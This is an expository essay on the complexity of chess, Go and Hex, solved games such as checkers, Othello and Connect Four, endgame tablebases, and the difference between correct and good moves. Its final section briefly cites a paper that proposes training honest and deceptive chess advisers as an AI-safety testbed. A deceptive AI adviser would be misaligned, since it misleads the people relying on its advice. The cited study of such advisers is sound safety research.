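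The time hierarchy theorem, proved in 1965, shows that some problems in EXP have no fast method. A program with more time can run any faster program on a given input and then return the opposite answer, so it solves a problem that no faster program can. The proof depends on no unproved assumption, so neither does the theorem about chess.

Fraenkel and Lichtenstein left out the fifty-move rule, however, and without it a game on a large board can last exponentially many moves. Regan (2010), in *Can We Solve Chess One Day?*, explains that if a generalised version of the rule limits the length of the game, the problem is complete for PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. A complete problem is in the class and at least as hard as every other problem in it. Chess with this limit needs only moderate memory because the computer can explore one line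 of play at a time and forget it before starting the next. Researchers believe that PSPACE contains problems outside P, but nobody has proved it. The unconditional theorem therefore applies only to chess without the rule, and the difficulty of the version closer to the real game depends on a conjecture.

Go has a similar complication, because what has been proved about its difficulty depends on which repeated positions the rules forbid. Lichtenstein and Sipser (1980) proved that Go on boards of any size is at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE. In 1983 J. M. Robson proved that it is complete for EXP if the rules forbid only the immediate recapture of a single stone that would restore the previous position. Many rule sets forbid a return to any earlier position, and the exact difficulty under those rules is unknown. Stefan Reisch proved in 1981 that Hex is complete for PSPACE, which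 is consistent with every game of Hex ending by the time the board is full.

| Game on boards of any size | Known difficulty | Does it lie outside P? |
|---|---|---|
| Chess with no limit on length | complete for EXP | yes |
| Chess with a generalised fifty-move rule | complete for PSPACE | yes, if P and PSPACE differ |
| Go with a ban on immediate recapture only | complete for EXP | yes |
| Go with a ban on any repeated position | at least as hard as PSPACE | yes, if P and PSPACE differ |
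| Hex | complete for PSPACE | yes, if P and PSPACE differ |

All these results are about arbitrary positions, and a game's starting position may be much easier to evaluate. Strategy stealing proves that the first player can force a win from an empty Hex board of any size, so no computation is needed to find its value.

Progress on separating P from PSPACE has been slow. *Year in Review 2025*, a complexity theory round-up, names a theorem by Ryan Williams as the year's highlight. The theorem shows that any computation that takes $t$ steps can run in roughly $\sqrt t$ memory, so some problems solvable with memory $s$ need nearly $s^2$ steps. Separating the classes would require finding a problem in PSPACE for which the number of steps needed outgrows every fixed power of $s$.

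A proof that P differs from NP would also show that P differs from PSPACE, because NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, lies inside PSPACE. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published proofs of an algebraic counterpart, that VP differs from VNP, meaning no efficient sequence of additions and multiplications computes certain polynomials. 张 (2026) reported in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* that Varun Kanade at Oxford thinks the P versus NP question still needs new mathematical methods.

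### What growing boards imply about one board

These theorems describe $n \times n$ boards as $n$ grows, so strictly speaking they imply nothing about chess on the ordinary 64-square board. Of three programs that print "White wins", "draw" and "Black wins" respectively, one gives the correct value of the starting position almost instantly. A complete lookup table for the ordinary board would also answer every question in one step. The theorems don't rule out a fast, compact rule that works for $n=8$ but fails on larger boards.

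A problem's difficulty as its size grows can be very different from its difficulty at a fixed size. In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 1999 conjecture that any method for 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of three-part conditions, takes exponential time. According to *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (Voss, 2026), Anthropic's algorithm beats brute force only when there are more than $10^{10000}$ variables. 3-SAT therefore became easier in theory but stayed just as hard at every size anyone will meet. A problem can also be hard in theory but easy at the sizes people care about.

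Regan calls the question about the ordinary board one of concrete complexity. Larry Stockmeyer and Albert Meyer answered one such question in *Cosmological Lower Bound on the Circuit Complexity of a Small Problem in Logic* (2002). They proved that any circuit that can decide whether sentences of up to 610 symbols in a certain logical language are true needs at least $10^{125}$ components, more than would fit in the known universe. Nobody has proved a comparable bound for chess. The evidence therefore supports the claim that nobody knows a tractable criterion of correct play in chess, but not the claim that none can exist.

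Fraenkel's "rather unlikely" still seems a fair judgement, though the theorem about large boards may not be the best support for it, because the positions in its proof need plenty of room. Endgames on the ordinary board give more direct evidence. People have computed the values of all positions with a few pieces left. Regan, a complexity theorist and international master, wrote that the pattern of wins and draws looks random, and that nobody knew how to evaluate even one such position with much less computation than working backwards through the whole endgame. If chess had a simple rule like the one for Nim, you might expect to see traces of it in these endgames.

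The values can't be random in the usual sense, since the rules of chess determine them all and fit on half a page. Regan suggests that the full table of values may be "computationally deep", meaning that it has a short description but takes a very long time to produce from any short description. Chess lacks a description that is both short and quick to use. *Belief and Incompleteness*, an abstract from the research institute SRI, illustrates the difference between knowing the rules and knowing the values with an example of two chess programs. Both know the rules, and the rules determine whether White can force a win, so the programs conclude that they must know the answer and have no reason to play.

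### Checking somebody else's claim

A tester only has to check a program's move, not find correct play. Checking an answer is often much easier than finding one. For example, you can check a finished sudoku in a minute, even if it took a long time to solve.

An ordinary engine returns nothing that would help with such a check. The introduction to Regan's post recalls that Ken Thompson, who built the champion chess program Belle, gave this as the reason chess programs were so hard to get right. He explained that a program looked at a huge set of positions and then produced one move. If the move was legal, the programmer couldn't tell that anything had gone wrong unless the move led to an unexpected loss.

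The program could also return its reasons. If it claims a forced mate in two, it can list its first move and a mating answer to each of the opponent's 30 or so replies, and a tester can check the list by hand. At 30 replies a turn, a mate in five takes $30^4=810{,}000$ lines, which a computer can easily check, but a mate in twenty takes about $10^{28}$. Such a list also doesn't prove that a move was a mistake. If a player makes a move that allows a mate in five, the list proves that the new position is lost, but the old position may have been lost too.

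In theory, a tester can use an interactive proof to check a claim about a game without reading most of the list. In an interactive proof, a verifier with an ordinary computer and a source of random numbers asks a series of questions of an untrusted prover with unlimited computing power. An honest prover can always convince the verifier of a true claim, but any prover will almost certainly fail to convince it of a false one.

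A two-move game shows how this works. White chooses $y$, which must be 0 or 1. Black then chooses $x$, also 0 or 1, and White wins if the two numbers are equal. Black can always win by picking the other number, but a dishonest prover claims that White can force a win.

The verifier turns the game into arithmetic, with 1 for a White win and 0 for a loss. The final result is

$$f(x,y)=1-x-y+2xy$$

which equals 1 when the numbers match and 0 when they don't. When Black is to move, White wins only if both of Black's choices lose for Black, so the value is the product $g(y)=f(0,y)\,f(1,y)=y-y^2$. When White is to move, one winning choice is enough, and the value of the game is

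$$1-(1-g(0))(1-g(1))=0$$

These formulas also have values when $x$ and $y$ are numbers like 5 or 7, which mean nothing in the game. The verifier uses such numbers to catch the prover:

1. The verifier asks for the formula for $g(y)$. The true one would give the game the value 0, so the prover has to send a false one, for example $g(y)=1$.
2. The verifier confirms that this formula gives the claimed value of 1, then picks a random number, say $y=5$. The prover is now committed to $g(5)=1$, although the true value is $5-25=-20$.
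3. The verifier asks for the formula for $f(x,5)$. The true one is $9x-4$, whose values at 0 and 1 multiply to −20. The prover needs them to multiply to 1 and has to send another false formula, for example $f(x,5)=1$.
4. The verifier picks another random number, say $x=7$, and works out $f(7,5)=1-7-5+70=59$ without any help. The prover's formula gives 1, so the verifier rejects the claim.

The prover can cheat successfully only if the verifier randomly picks a number for which the true and false formulas agree. At the first step, the verifier accepts only formulas with no power higher than $y^2$, and two different formulas of that kind agree for at most two numbers. At the third step, it accepts only formulas with no power higher than $x$, and two different ones agree for at most one number. If the verifier chooses among a million numbers, the prover's chance of success is at most three in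 a million.

A longer game needs more rounds, including some that keep the formulas from getting too long, but the verifier's work grows only as a power of the number of moves, while the number of lines of play grows exponentially. Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan developed the technique, and in 1990 Adi Shamir used it to prove that IP = PSPACE, where IP is the class of problems for which such a conversation can establish the answer. The result covers $n$-by-$n$ chess with a limit on the length of games, and in principle ordinary chess too, because the fifty-move rule limits how long a game can last.

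In endless $n$-by-$n$ chess, a game can last exponentially many moves, so a conversation that follows it from one choice to the next would need exponentially many rounds. IP contains nothing outside PSPACE, so a cleverer conversation won't help unless EXP and PSPACE are the same class, which most researchers doubt. A verifier can avoid this limit if it can question two provers who cannot communicate with each other. László Babai, Fortnow and Lund proved in 1991 that such conversations can establish the answer to any problem in EXP, and to harder problems as well.

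Testers of chess engines can't use any of this today, because nobody has a prover. Besides playing perfectly, an honest prover would have to work out formulas that combine the results of all possible lines of play, including the formulas' values at numbers that correspond to no move. An engine's evaluations are estimates, so they would fail one of the verifier's arithmetic checks.

### Forecasts about solving chess

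In September 2026 Elon Musk wrote on X that the number of chess moves that are "not utterly stupid" is tiny, and that chess will one day be "fully solved like checkers". Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Is Insisting He Knows More About Chess Than Chess.com*, quotes him as adding that an artificial superintelligence will find ways to "solve and compress" that people cannot comprehend. In 2024 he had predicted that chess would be solved within ten years. Emil Sutovsky, FIDE's chief executive, replied that people could not yet solve all positions with nine pieces, Odisha TV reported, whereas a chess game starts with 32.

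In 2026, Chess.com replied to Elon Musk that possible chess games outnumber the atoms in the observable universe by 40 orders of magnitude, and that solving chess would mean mapping every game. Musk replied that there are about 40 orders of magnitude fewer legal positions than atoms. Gomez (2026) noted in *Chess Website Humiliates Elon Musk on X* that they were counting different things. Musk's number is more relevant, and Chess.com was wrong that a solution has to cover every game. But $10^{44}$ positions are still far too many to go through one by one.

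Musk's remark about stupid moves is partly right. Dornbusch (2026), in *Elon Musk affirme que les échecs seront « entièrement résolus »*, grants that only a few moves in each position are worth serious thought and that engines depend on this, but points out that "solved" has a strict meaning. A proof that White can force a win may leave out White's stupid moves, but it must include an answer to every stupid move by Black, even if most of those answers are short.

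In 2024 Musk argued that computers would soon play chess perfectly because they already play it so much better than people, but their superiority to people is weak evidence for that. Edgar Allan Poe confused strong play with perfect play in an 1836 essay on a famous chess-playing automaton. According to Shannon, Poe assumed that a machine that always wins is as easy to design as one that wins occasionally, and inferred from the automaton's defeats that a person was operating it. A person was, but Shannon called the argument a non sequitur. Arbital's *Mechanical Turk (example)* observes that even someone who knows how to solve a problem with unlimited computing power might be 47 years away from a solution that a real machine can run. Shannon's paper came 47 years before IBM's Deep Blue, which played skilfully but not perfectly, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

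The mathematician and biophysicist Hans-Joachim Bremermann argued in 1965 that the laws of physics will prevent any computer from ever examining the whole game tree of chess. He reasoned that a kilogram of matter can process at most about $10^{50}$ bits a second, so a computer with the mass of the Earth, running for ten billion years, would process fewer than $10^{93}$ bits, far short of the $10^{120}$ lines in the tree. This limit does not rule out examining all $10^{44}$ chess positions, but it does rule out examining all $10^{170}$ Go positions. Bremermann left open the possibility that a computer might play perfectly or nearly so by combining approximate analysis with a limited search.

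Musk's hope for compression is a hope that a person or machine will find a tractable criterion. No theorem rules this out for the ordinary board, and because the forecast says only "one day", it can't be proved wrong by any particular date. Jonathan Schaeffer, who led the team that solved checkers in 2007, is more cautious. Checkers has only about the square root of the number of positions in chess, and he said that even attempting to solve chess would need a breakthrough such as quantum computing. Quantum computing might not be enough, since the known quantum algorithms for evaluating a game tree take about as many steps as the square root of the number of lines, which is no better than alpha-beta pruning at its best. Schaeffer still did not rule out a solution, saying he had learned from sixteen years of work on checkers never to underestimate advances in technology.

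## Solved games and endgame tablebases

Nobody can work through all of chess, but people have worked through several smaller games, as well as chess positions with only a few pieces left. They can look up the value of any position in some games, but in others they know little beyond who wins from the starting position.

### Three degrees of solving

In his 1994 doctoral thesis, Victor Allis sorted solved games by how much the solvers know. As Takizawa (2024) explains in *Semi-Strongly Solved*, an ultra-weak solution proves the value of the starting position but may not supply a strategy. A weak solution also supplies a strategy that guarantees this value from the start, whatever the opponent does. A strong solution gives the value and correct play for every position that legal play can reach. Researchers usually also require the solution to run on reasonable computing resources, because otherwise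 writing down the backward induction algorithm could count as solving chess.

Strategy stealing gives an ultra-weak solution of Hex, which proves that the first player can force a win but doesn't show how. If a program moves first and loses, a tester therefore knows that it made a mistake, but not which move was wrong.

A weak solution gives the tester one safe move for each position the strategy can meet. If neither side has made a mistake so far and the program picks that move, it has played correctly, but a different move may also be correct. Agreement with the strategy is therefore a sound but incomplete test, and it stops being sound once the opponent has made a mistake. Takizawa's example is a strategy that guarantees a draw in a drawn game. If the opponent blunders into a lost position, the strategy may turn the win into a draw, which is a mistake even though it guaranteed only a draw.

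With a strong solution, the tester can check any move by looking up the position's value before and after it and comparing the two. This method catches every mistake and never flags a correct move.

Takizawa proposes a degree of solution between weak and strong, which he calls semi-strong. It is defined using a reference player who has one chosen correct move for each position and always makes it. A semi-strong solution gives the exact value of every position that can arise when this player moves first or second against opponents who may play anything. When a program plays against the reference player, the values before and after each of the program's moves are known, so a tester can mark each move as correct or a mistake. The tester may not be able to do this for the program's games against other opponents.

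### Retrograde analysis

An endgame tablebase is a strong solution of a small part of chess. It gives the value of every position with a given set of pieces, and programmers compute it by retrograde analysis.

Take the ending in which White has a king and a rook and Black has only a king. There are 64 × 63 × 62 = 249,984 ways to put three pieces on the board, and either side may have the move, so a program has about half a million positions to consider. It first discards the illegal ones, such as those with the two kings side by side. Then it does the following:

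1. Among the positions with Black to move, mark every checkmate as lost for Black.
2. Among the positions with White to move, mark as won every one from which White has a move to a marked position.
3. Among the positions with Black to move, mark as lost every one in which Black has a legal move and all of Black's legal moves lead to marked positions.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a round adds no new marks. Every position still unmarked is a draw.

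Here are four positions in the order the program marks them. Letters label the columns, starting from White's left, and digits number the rows, starting from White's side.

| White king | Rook | Black king | To move | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b6 | h8 | b8 | Black | lost | checkmate |
| b6 | h1 | b8 | White | won in 1 | the rook goes to h8 |
| b6 | h1 | a8 | Black | lost | the king's only legal move is to b8 |
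| c6 | h1 | a8 | White | won in 2 | the king goes to b6 |

If Black's king can take the rook, only the two kings remain and the game is a draw, so the program never marks that position as lost. The program stops after marking the positions in which White needs 16 moves to checkmate, because no win in this ending takes longer.

Steps 2 and 3 implement Kalmár's two rules for winning positions. The unmarked positions are draws for the same reason as in Ewerhart's proof. From an unmarked position, White cannot move to a marked one, and Black never has to move to one.

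With more pieces, either side may be able to win, so the program has to mark wins for both. It also needs finished tables for every ending that a capture or a promotion could lead to. Real programs save time by taking moves back from the newly marked positions instead of scanning every position in every round.

A table usually also gives the distance to victory, and *Op1*, an announcement by the free chess site Lichess, describes three ways to measure it. The first counts the moves to checkmate. The second counts the moves to checkmate or to a capture or promotion that keeps the win. The third counts the moves to checkmate or to any capture or pawn move that keeps the win, because captures and pawn moves reset the fifty-move count. Only the third reliably leads a player to a win within the fifty-move rule when one exists. A table that ignores the rule can list a position as won when a player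 could claim a draw.

### How far the chess tables reach

Moscow State University's Lomonosov tables covered the seven-piece endings, counting the kings, in 2012. The programmers Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man finished the first free set, the Syzygy tables, in 2018 (revoof, *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*). They take up about 18 terabytes and cover about $4.2\times10^{14}$ legal positions.

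The longest forced checkmate with seven pieces takes 549 moves. In 2006 Marc Bourzutschky and Yakov Konoval found a position without pawns in which the winning side needs 517 moves to force a favourable capture or checkmate, so the position is a draw under the fifty-move rule.

With eight pieces there are about $3.8\times10^{16}$ legal positions, almost a hundred times as many as with seven. Promotions make these tables especially hard to compute one ending at a time. For an ending with a rook and three pawns against a rook and one pawn, Lichess counts 175 eight-piece endings that promotions could lead to, and an error in any of them could spread to the tables that depend on it. Considering only promotions to a queen would cut the number to 8, but the program would then get some positions wrong.

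Bourzutschky found a large group of positions for which most of this work is unnecessary. Each has a white pawn and a black pawn facing each other on the same file, so neither can promote before a capture. Any capture leads to a seven-piece position, whose value is already known. If another pawn promotes without capturing, the two facing pawns are still there, so the new position is also in the group. A program can therefore start with endings whose only pawns are the two facing each other, then add other pawns one at a time.

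Bourzutschky and Niklas Fiekas began working together on these tables in 2025, and Lichess later put them online with Bourzutschky. The tables fill 63 tebibytes and contain only 1.3% of all legal eight-piece positions, but they cover about half of the eight-piece endings that people reach in games, because the starting position has eight pairs of facing pawns and at least one pair often survives. They include a position from the ninth game of the 1984 world championship match between Anatoly Karpov and Garry Kasparov, in which Black's only drawing move at move 66 was bishop to h1. According to Lichess, it took about thirty years to establish this convincingly.

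A complete eight-piece set is still some way off. Ronald de Man, posting as syzygy in *disk-based 8-piece TB generator*, announced in May 2026 that he had written a program that could in principle compute all 2,520 tables on ordinary hardware. He had finished two. Four knights against two rooks took his computer less than six hours, but that table is unusually small because many of its pieces are identical, and the largest tables without pawns would be about 48 times as big. He expected the whole set to fill 1.5 to 2 petabytes. When another programmer, Urban Koistinen, proposed computing the tables on 150 large hard drives at about five hours per table, de Man replied that this was far too optimistic. By then he thought the computation looked quite doable and the real problem was finding someone to store the result.

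### Checkers

Checkers starts with 24 pieces and has about $5\times10^{20}$ possible positions. Jonathan Schaeffer's team at the University of Alberta started working on the game in 1989 and was using more than 200 processors at the peak in 1992.

The team worked from both ends of the game, using retrograde analysis to build tables from the end. In the 1990s they covered all 444 billion positions with up to eight pieces, then stopped for lack of computing power and resumed in November 2001. By June 2003 they had 13 trillion positions in 148 gigabytes, as Schaeffer, Björnsson and colleagues report in *Building the Checkers 10-Piece Endgame Databases*. The finished tables for up to ten pieces hold 39 trillion positions in 237 gigabytes, according to IEEE Spectrum's *checkers solved*. That is about 154 positions per byte, which is possible because neighbouring entries often have the same value.

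A second program searched forward from the start of the game until it reached positions in the tables. It did not have to reach all of them, because proving that a player can at least draw takes only one good move at each of that player's turns. In 2007 Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues announced in *Checkers Is Solved* that the game is a draw. Their solution is weak, meaning that it includes a strategy that never loses with either colour.

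### Othello

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc flips every line of enemy discs trapped between it and another disc of its own colour, and the player with more discs at the end wins. The game has roughly $10^{28}$ positions, about twenty million times as many as checkers.

Takizawa (2023), in *Othello is Solved*, proved that it is a draw. He used Edax, a strong Othello engine by Richard Delorme that can play out the last part of the game exactly. He divided the work into three stages:

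1. He listed the 2,958,551 different positions that have 50 empty squares left and at least one legal move, and had Edax estimate the value of each. From these he selected 2,587 positions. If the predictions for all of them were right, the starting position had to be a draw.
2. For each of the 2,587 positions, another program predicted which positions with 36 empty squares would be enough to prove the result.
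3. Edax solved those positions exactly. Whenever a result contradicted the prediction, the program in stage 2 took account of it and chose more positions to solve.

By the time no positions remained to be solved, Edax had searched 1,505,367,525 positions with 36 empty squares, examining about a billion further positions for each, or $1.5\times10^{18}$ in all. At the speed Takizawa gives, this would take a single three-gigahertz processor core about 1,300 years.

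*「オセロが解けた」を白黒ハッキリさせようじゃないか* (山名, 2024), an explanation for Japanese students, suggests why Takizawa divided the game at these points. Engines evaluate positions after the first ten moves very accurately, and they can solve the last 36 moves exactly, though slowly. The 14 moves in between are harder to predict, so his program started with rough estimates there and corrected them as exact results came in.

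The predictions affected only how much work Takizawa had to do. A wrong guess made Edax solve a position the proof didn't need, but the proof uses only the exact results. He also couldn't leave out positions that looked hopeless for one side, and much of the computation went into them. He suspects that Edax estimates such positions badly because they rarely come up in real games.

Some readers contested the proof. In *Othello is solved (weakly)*, a forum thread that ernest started in November 2023, John Kominek questioned a change Takizawa had made to Edax. Engines often save time by assuming that a position's score lies within a narrow range, and search again if it doesn't. Takizawa had widened that range in the preliminary searches. Kominek could not tell from the paper whether Takizawa had also turned off the shortcuts that skip moves merely because they look poor. Using those shortcuts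 would ruin a proof. Delorme answered that the range affects the speed of the search, not its result, and that Edax already turns off the dangerous shortcuts when it solves a position. He then read the modified code and approved it. On 37 test positions, the old and new versions examined almost the same number of positions. De Man pointed out that such a small test did not show that the change helped, but his point was about speed. Kominek's objection therefore fails, and the paper, now in its third version, still concludes that Othello is weakly solved.

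Takizawa says that his solution only just qualifies. His never-losing player uses a table while more than 36 squares are empty and then switches to Edax, which needs a lot of computation for some of the positions where the switch happens. He also does not guarantee that his player will exploit an opponent's blunder. He achieved that guarantee for 6×6 Othello in his later paper on semi-strong solving, whose journal version appeared in November 2026.

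### Connect Four

In Connect Four, players drop discs into a grid with seven columns and six rows, and whoever first gets four in a row wins. James Allen solved the game in 1988, and Allis solved it independently two weeks later. The player who moves first can force a win by starting in the centre column. In 1995 John Tromp stored the value of every position with eight discs, which lets a program work out the value of any later position in seconds. Researchers still believed that a table of every position's value was out of reach.

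Böck (2025) produced the table in *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 ConnectFour on Consumer Grade Hardware*. Connect Four has 4,531,985,219,092 positions on a 7 × 6 board, and one core of an ordinary desktop processor labelled them all in 47 hours, using 128 gigabytes of memory. The finished table takes up 89.6 gigabytes.

Böck stored sets of positions as binary decision diagrams instead of listing the positions one by one. These diagrams are flow charts of yes-or-no questions about the board. Answering the questions for a given position leads to "yes" if it belongs to the set and "no" if it doesn't. The program stores identical parts of a chart only once, so a chart can be far smaller than the set it describes, and the program can combine two sets of billions of positions without listing either. Stefan Edelkamp and Peter Kissmann had earlier needed 85 yes-or-no variables to describe a board. Böck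 needed only 50 because he marked the lowest empty cell in each column and used a single variable for each disc below it.

His program first moved forward from the empty board and built a chart of all reachable positions for each number of discs. It then used backward induction from the full board to split each chart into won, drawn and lost positions. Because every move adds a disc, no position can repeat, so a single backward pass is enough.

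A tester can mark any move by looking it up. Of the seven possible first moves, one wins, two draw and four lose.

Takizawa used this table to compare what each degree of solving requires for the same game. The search looked up every value in advance, so it always tried a best move first.

| Solution of Connect Four | Positions needed |
|---|---|
| weak | 96,450,672 |
| semi-strong | 499,443,974 |
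| strong | 4,531,985,219,092 |

A semi-strong solution requires about five times as many positions as a weak one, but a strong solution requires over nine thousand times as many as a semi-strong one.

All three games took more work to solve than the square root of their number of positions, which some had hoped might be enough. For Connect Four the square root is about two million, and the weak solution needed 45 times that even with perfect guidance. Schaeffer's team did about $10^{14}$ calculations for checkers, several thousand times the square root of its positions. Takizawa's figure for Othello is about fifteen thousand times the square root. Three games, counted in different ways, are weak evidence for a forecast about chess, but at ten thousand times the square root, a proof for chess would involve about $2\times10^{26}$ positions. A machine that examined $10^{18}$ positions a second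 would need under two seconds for Takizawa's work on Othello and about seven years for chess.

### How anyone knows that a solution is right

Schaeffer told the journalist Kenneth Chang that his result was a computational proof and "certainly not a formal mathematical proof", since nobody can check every calculation the computers made. A programming error, or a memory fault that changes a single bit, could leave a wrong value that looks the same as a correct one.

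One safeguard is to have someone else repeat the computation. De Man compared his table for four knights against two rooks with Bourzutschky's, and the statistics were identical. Both have 59,408,961,325 positions that White wins with the move, for example, so the agreement is unlikely to be luck. He noticed that the longest win for White in his table starts from a position in which two knights give check at once, which cannot happen in a legal game. He kept such positions because removing them would have changed his totals and spoiled the comparison. Two programmers can still make the same mistake about the rules, which comparing their tables would not reveal.

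Böck's position counts agree with Tromp's, and his table agrees with an earlier partial solution. 山名 noted in late 2023 that nobody had yet repeated the computation for Othello. To avoid errors, Takizawa relies mainly on his hardware, most of which had error-correcting memory. He has also published his results and programs so that others can recalculate any part.

Anyone can check part of the Othello proof without repeating all of it. Edax takes about half a minute on average for each position with 36 empty squares, so one processor core could recheck 500 randomly chosen ones in about four hours. If one result in a hundred were wrong, this sample would almost certainly include an error. But it would almost certainly miss a single wrong result among 1.5 billion, and in principle one wrong result can invalidate a proof.

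With a complete table, a tester can confirm that each value follows from the values one move later, without trusting the program that made the table. In Connect Four, this check proves the table correct because every line of play ends in a finished game. In chess, positions can repeat, so wrong values can pass the check. Suppose White can move from position A to position B, and Black's only move from B leads back to A. If the table lists both as won for White, each value follows from the other, but these moves never lead to checkmate. Recording each won position's distance to checkmate solves this problem, because each must then lead to a position closer to checkmate, and A and B cannot each be closer than the other.

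A weak solution is harder to check because a program can play from it without most of the positions needed to prove it correct. For six-by-six Othello, Takizawa distinguishes the solution, which a program needs in order to play, from the certificate, which someone else would need to verify it. The solution has 97 million positions, and the certificate needs another 42.9 billion, nearly all of them only to show that some other move was no better.

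Joe Hurd took a stricter approach in 2005. He wrote the laws of chess as definitions in a theorem prover, a program that accepts a statement only if it follows by the rules of logic. He then built tables for all endings with up to four pieces and no pawns, each with a proof that it followed from the definitions. This rules out most programming errors. He still had to trust the separate program that handled his decision diagrams, and a reader still has to check that his definitions match the real laws of chess, though they are short enough for a person to read.

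In 2015 Filip Marić, Predrag Janičić and Marko Maliković used a theorem prover and an automatic solver to verify a strategy rather than a table. They proved that White, with a king and rook against a king, always wins by following a short set of instructions. Torres y Quevedo's 1914 machine played the same ending by similar rules, but those rules had no machine-checked proof.

### Whether a table is a criterion

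A person can learn the instructions that Marić and his colleagues verified, but not the table for four knights against two rooks. The table is still a formal criterion of correct play, because it provides an exact rule for deciding whether a move is correct without anyone's judgement: look up the positions before and after the move, and compare the results. A computer can apply this rule in a fraction of a second, so people have a tractable formal criterion for nearly all chess positions with up to seven pieces. The exceptions are the rare positions in which a player may still castle, which the tables leave out.

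A tablebase doesn't give players a reason for a move. ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview* (2022) remarks that "better" and "worse" lose their meaning for the positions a tablebase covers. Players use those words to explain moves, as when they say that a rook is better behind a pawn than in front of it. The tablebase shows that Kasparov could draw only with bishop to h1, but a player who wants to find such a move in the next game has to work out an explanation, which may have exceptions.

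A tester can mark moves without the explanation. A more serious limit is that a table covers only the positions somebody has computed, whereas Bouton's rule works for any piles of counters. With the seven-piece tables, a tester can mark every move of an ending in which each side has a rook and there are three pawns on the board. If each side has one more pawn, the tables don't cover the position until two pieces have been captured.

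## Correct moves and good moves

Even a complete table of chess would sort moves into very few groups. In a drawn position, a move either keeps the draw or loses, and every move that keeps the draw is equally correct. One such move might trade off the last pawns and leave an ending that a beginner could hold, while another might leave the opponent with only one safe reply, which looks absurd. In a lost position, every legal move is equally correct because they all lose.

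Suppose a player in a drawn position has two drawing moves to choose from. The opponent goes wrong 2% of the time after the first and 40% of the time after the second. Suppose also that the opponent's error always loses and that the game is otherwise a draw. With one point for a win and half a point for a draw, the expected scores are

$$0.02\times1+0.98\times\tfrac12=0.51\qquad\text{and}\qquad0.40\times1+0.60\times\tfrac12=0.70$$

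Over a hundred games, the second move earns 19 more points than the first. But the game value after either move is a draw, so a tester who looks up the values will find no difference between the moves.

A third move might lose to one reply that is hard to find and win against all the others. If this opponent finds that reply one time in ten, the move scores 0.90, which is better than the other two moves. It is still a mistake, because it loses to a perfect opponent and the other two moves draw. Whether a move is correct depends only on the position and the rules. A good move is one that raises the chance of a better result against a fallible opponent, so you can't tell how good a move is without knowing something about the opponent.

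### Ultra-strong solutions

In Nine Men's Morris, each player places nine stones on a board of 24 points and then slides them along the lines. A player who gets three in a row removes one of the opponent's stones, and a player who is down to two stones or cannot move loses. Ralph Gasser proved in the 1990s that the game is a draw. A program that plays from a full table of game values never loses, but it often draws, even against novices. Gévay and Danner (2014) explain in *Calculating Ultra-Strong and Extended Solutions for Nine Men's Morris* that such a program treats all draws alike, so it often moves into positions where it is one mistake away from losing and its opponent can play without difficulty.

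They set out to solve the game "ultra-strongly", a term they take from Jonathan Schaeffer and Robert Lake. An ultra-strong solution is a strategy that improves the chance of beating the game value against a fallible opponent. Despite the name, this is not a further degree of proof beyond a strong solution, since no theorem says how often an opponent will err. Gévay and Danner had to find a plausible way to rank the draws, and they did it in four steps:

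1. They grouped positions by how many stones each player has on the board and how many each still has to place.
2. They rated each group by the share of its positions that a player wins, counting a draw as half a win and averaging over who has the move.
3. They ranked the groups by these ratings, with positive ranks for groups that favour the player, negative ranks for groups that favour the opponent, and 0 for groups in which both have equally many stones on the board and none left to place.
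4. They gave each drawn position the rank of the group in which the game settles if one player steers for the highest rank and the other for the lowest.

Take endings with six stones against three. The side with six wins 40% of the positions in which it has the move and 3% of those in which it doesn't, and the rest are draws. The rating is therefore

$$\tfrac12\left(0.40+\tfrac{0.60}{2}+0.03+\tfrac{0.97}{2}\right)\approx0.61$$

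The fourth step is retrograde analysis with many possible outcomes instead of three. The program labels the wins and losses first, then the draws, from the most lopsided to the most even.

This calculation doesn't use records of people's errors, but it did involve some judgement. The program headed too readily for endings with eight stones against nine, so Gévay and Danner lowered the rank of that group by hand, and the program then won more games.

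They tested the result against an ordinary search program at four levels of strength, with at least 200 games in each match. They also tried a simpler ranking that used only the difference in the number of stones.

| Positions the opponent searched per move | Wins, ranking by share of wins | Wins, ranking by stones | Wins, game values only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 to 200,000 | 57% | 52% | 17% |
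| 200,000 to 400,000 | 42% | 51% | 21% |
| 400,000 to 800,000 | 28% | 36% | 17% |
| 800,000 to 1.6 million | 25% | 32% | 12% |

All three versions always played correctly, so a tester checking their moves against the table of game values would have found no mistakes. Gévay and Danner had expected the more elaborate ranking to do better than counting stones, but it did so only against the weakest opponent. Against people with the title of "master" on a games website, the version with the elaborate ranking won 18 of 36 games, and the version that used only game values won 11 of 47. Those samples are small, but chance would rarely produce so wide a gap.

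The ranking is still rough. In the standard game, 64% of drawn positions have rank 0, including the starting position, so the ranking often doesn't distinguish one draw from another. The program did better at Lasker Morris, a variant with ten stones per player in which players may slide a stone before they have placed them all. The starting position in that variant has a high rank, and the program won all 16 games in which it moved first. In Morabaraba, a variant with twelve stones per player, the first player can force a win, so a program that moves second starts from a lost position, where a ranking of draws doesn't help.

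Gévay and Danner also tried to set the opponent a hard problem by picking the correct move that leaves the fewest correct replies, but this had no significant effect. One reason may be that the only correct reply can be easy to find. In chess, if your opponent captures your queen and you can recapture, doing so is often your only correct move, and hardly anyone misses it.

### A perfect player with something left to learn

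In *Objective Truth versus Human Understanding in Mathematics and in Chess*, Häggström (2007) used thought experiments about all-knowing computers to argue that mathematics is a human activity as well as a search for objective truth. He and three co-authors restated the chess argument in *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*, which mainly proposes training honest and deceptive chess advisers.

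A player who knew the value of every position would never make a mistake and would almost always beat a human. Against a world-class opponent, the chance of winning might be 99%, though it could just as well be 90% or 99.9%. In a drawn position, the perfect player has no move that leads to a higher value. Some drawing moves lead to what players call a dead draw, which a grandmaster will never lose. Others force the opponent to find a difficult sequence of moves. The resulting positions have the same value but differ partly in how hard humans find them. To win more often, the perfect player would have to learn how people go wrong, by playing them or by studying their games.

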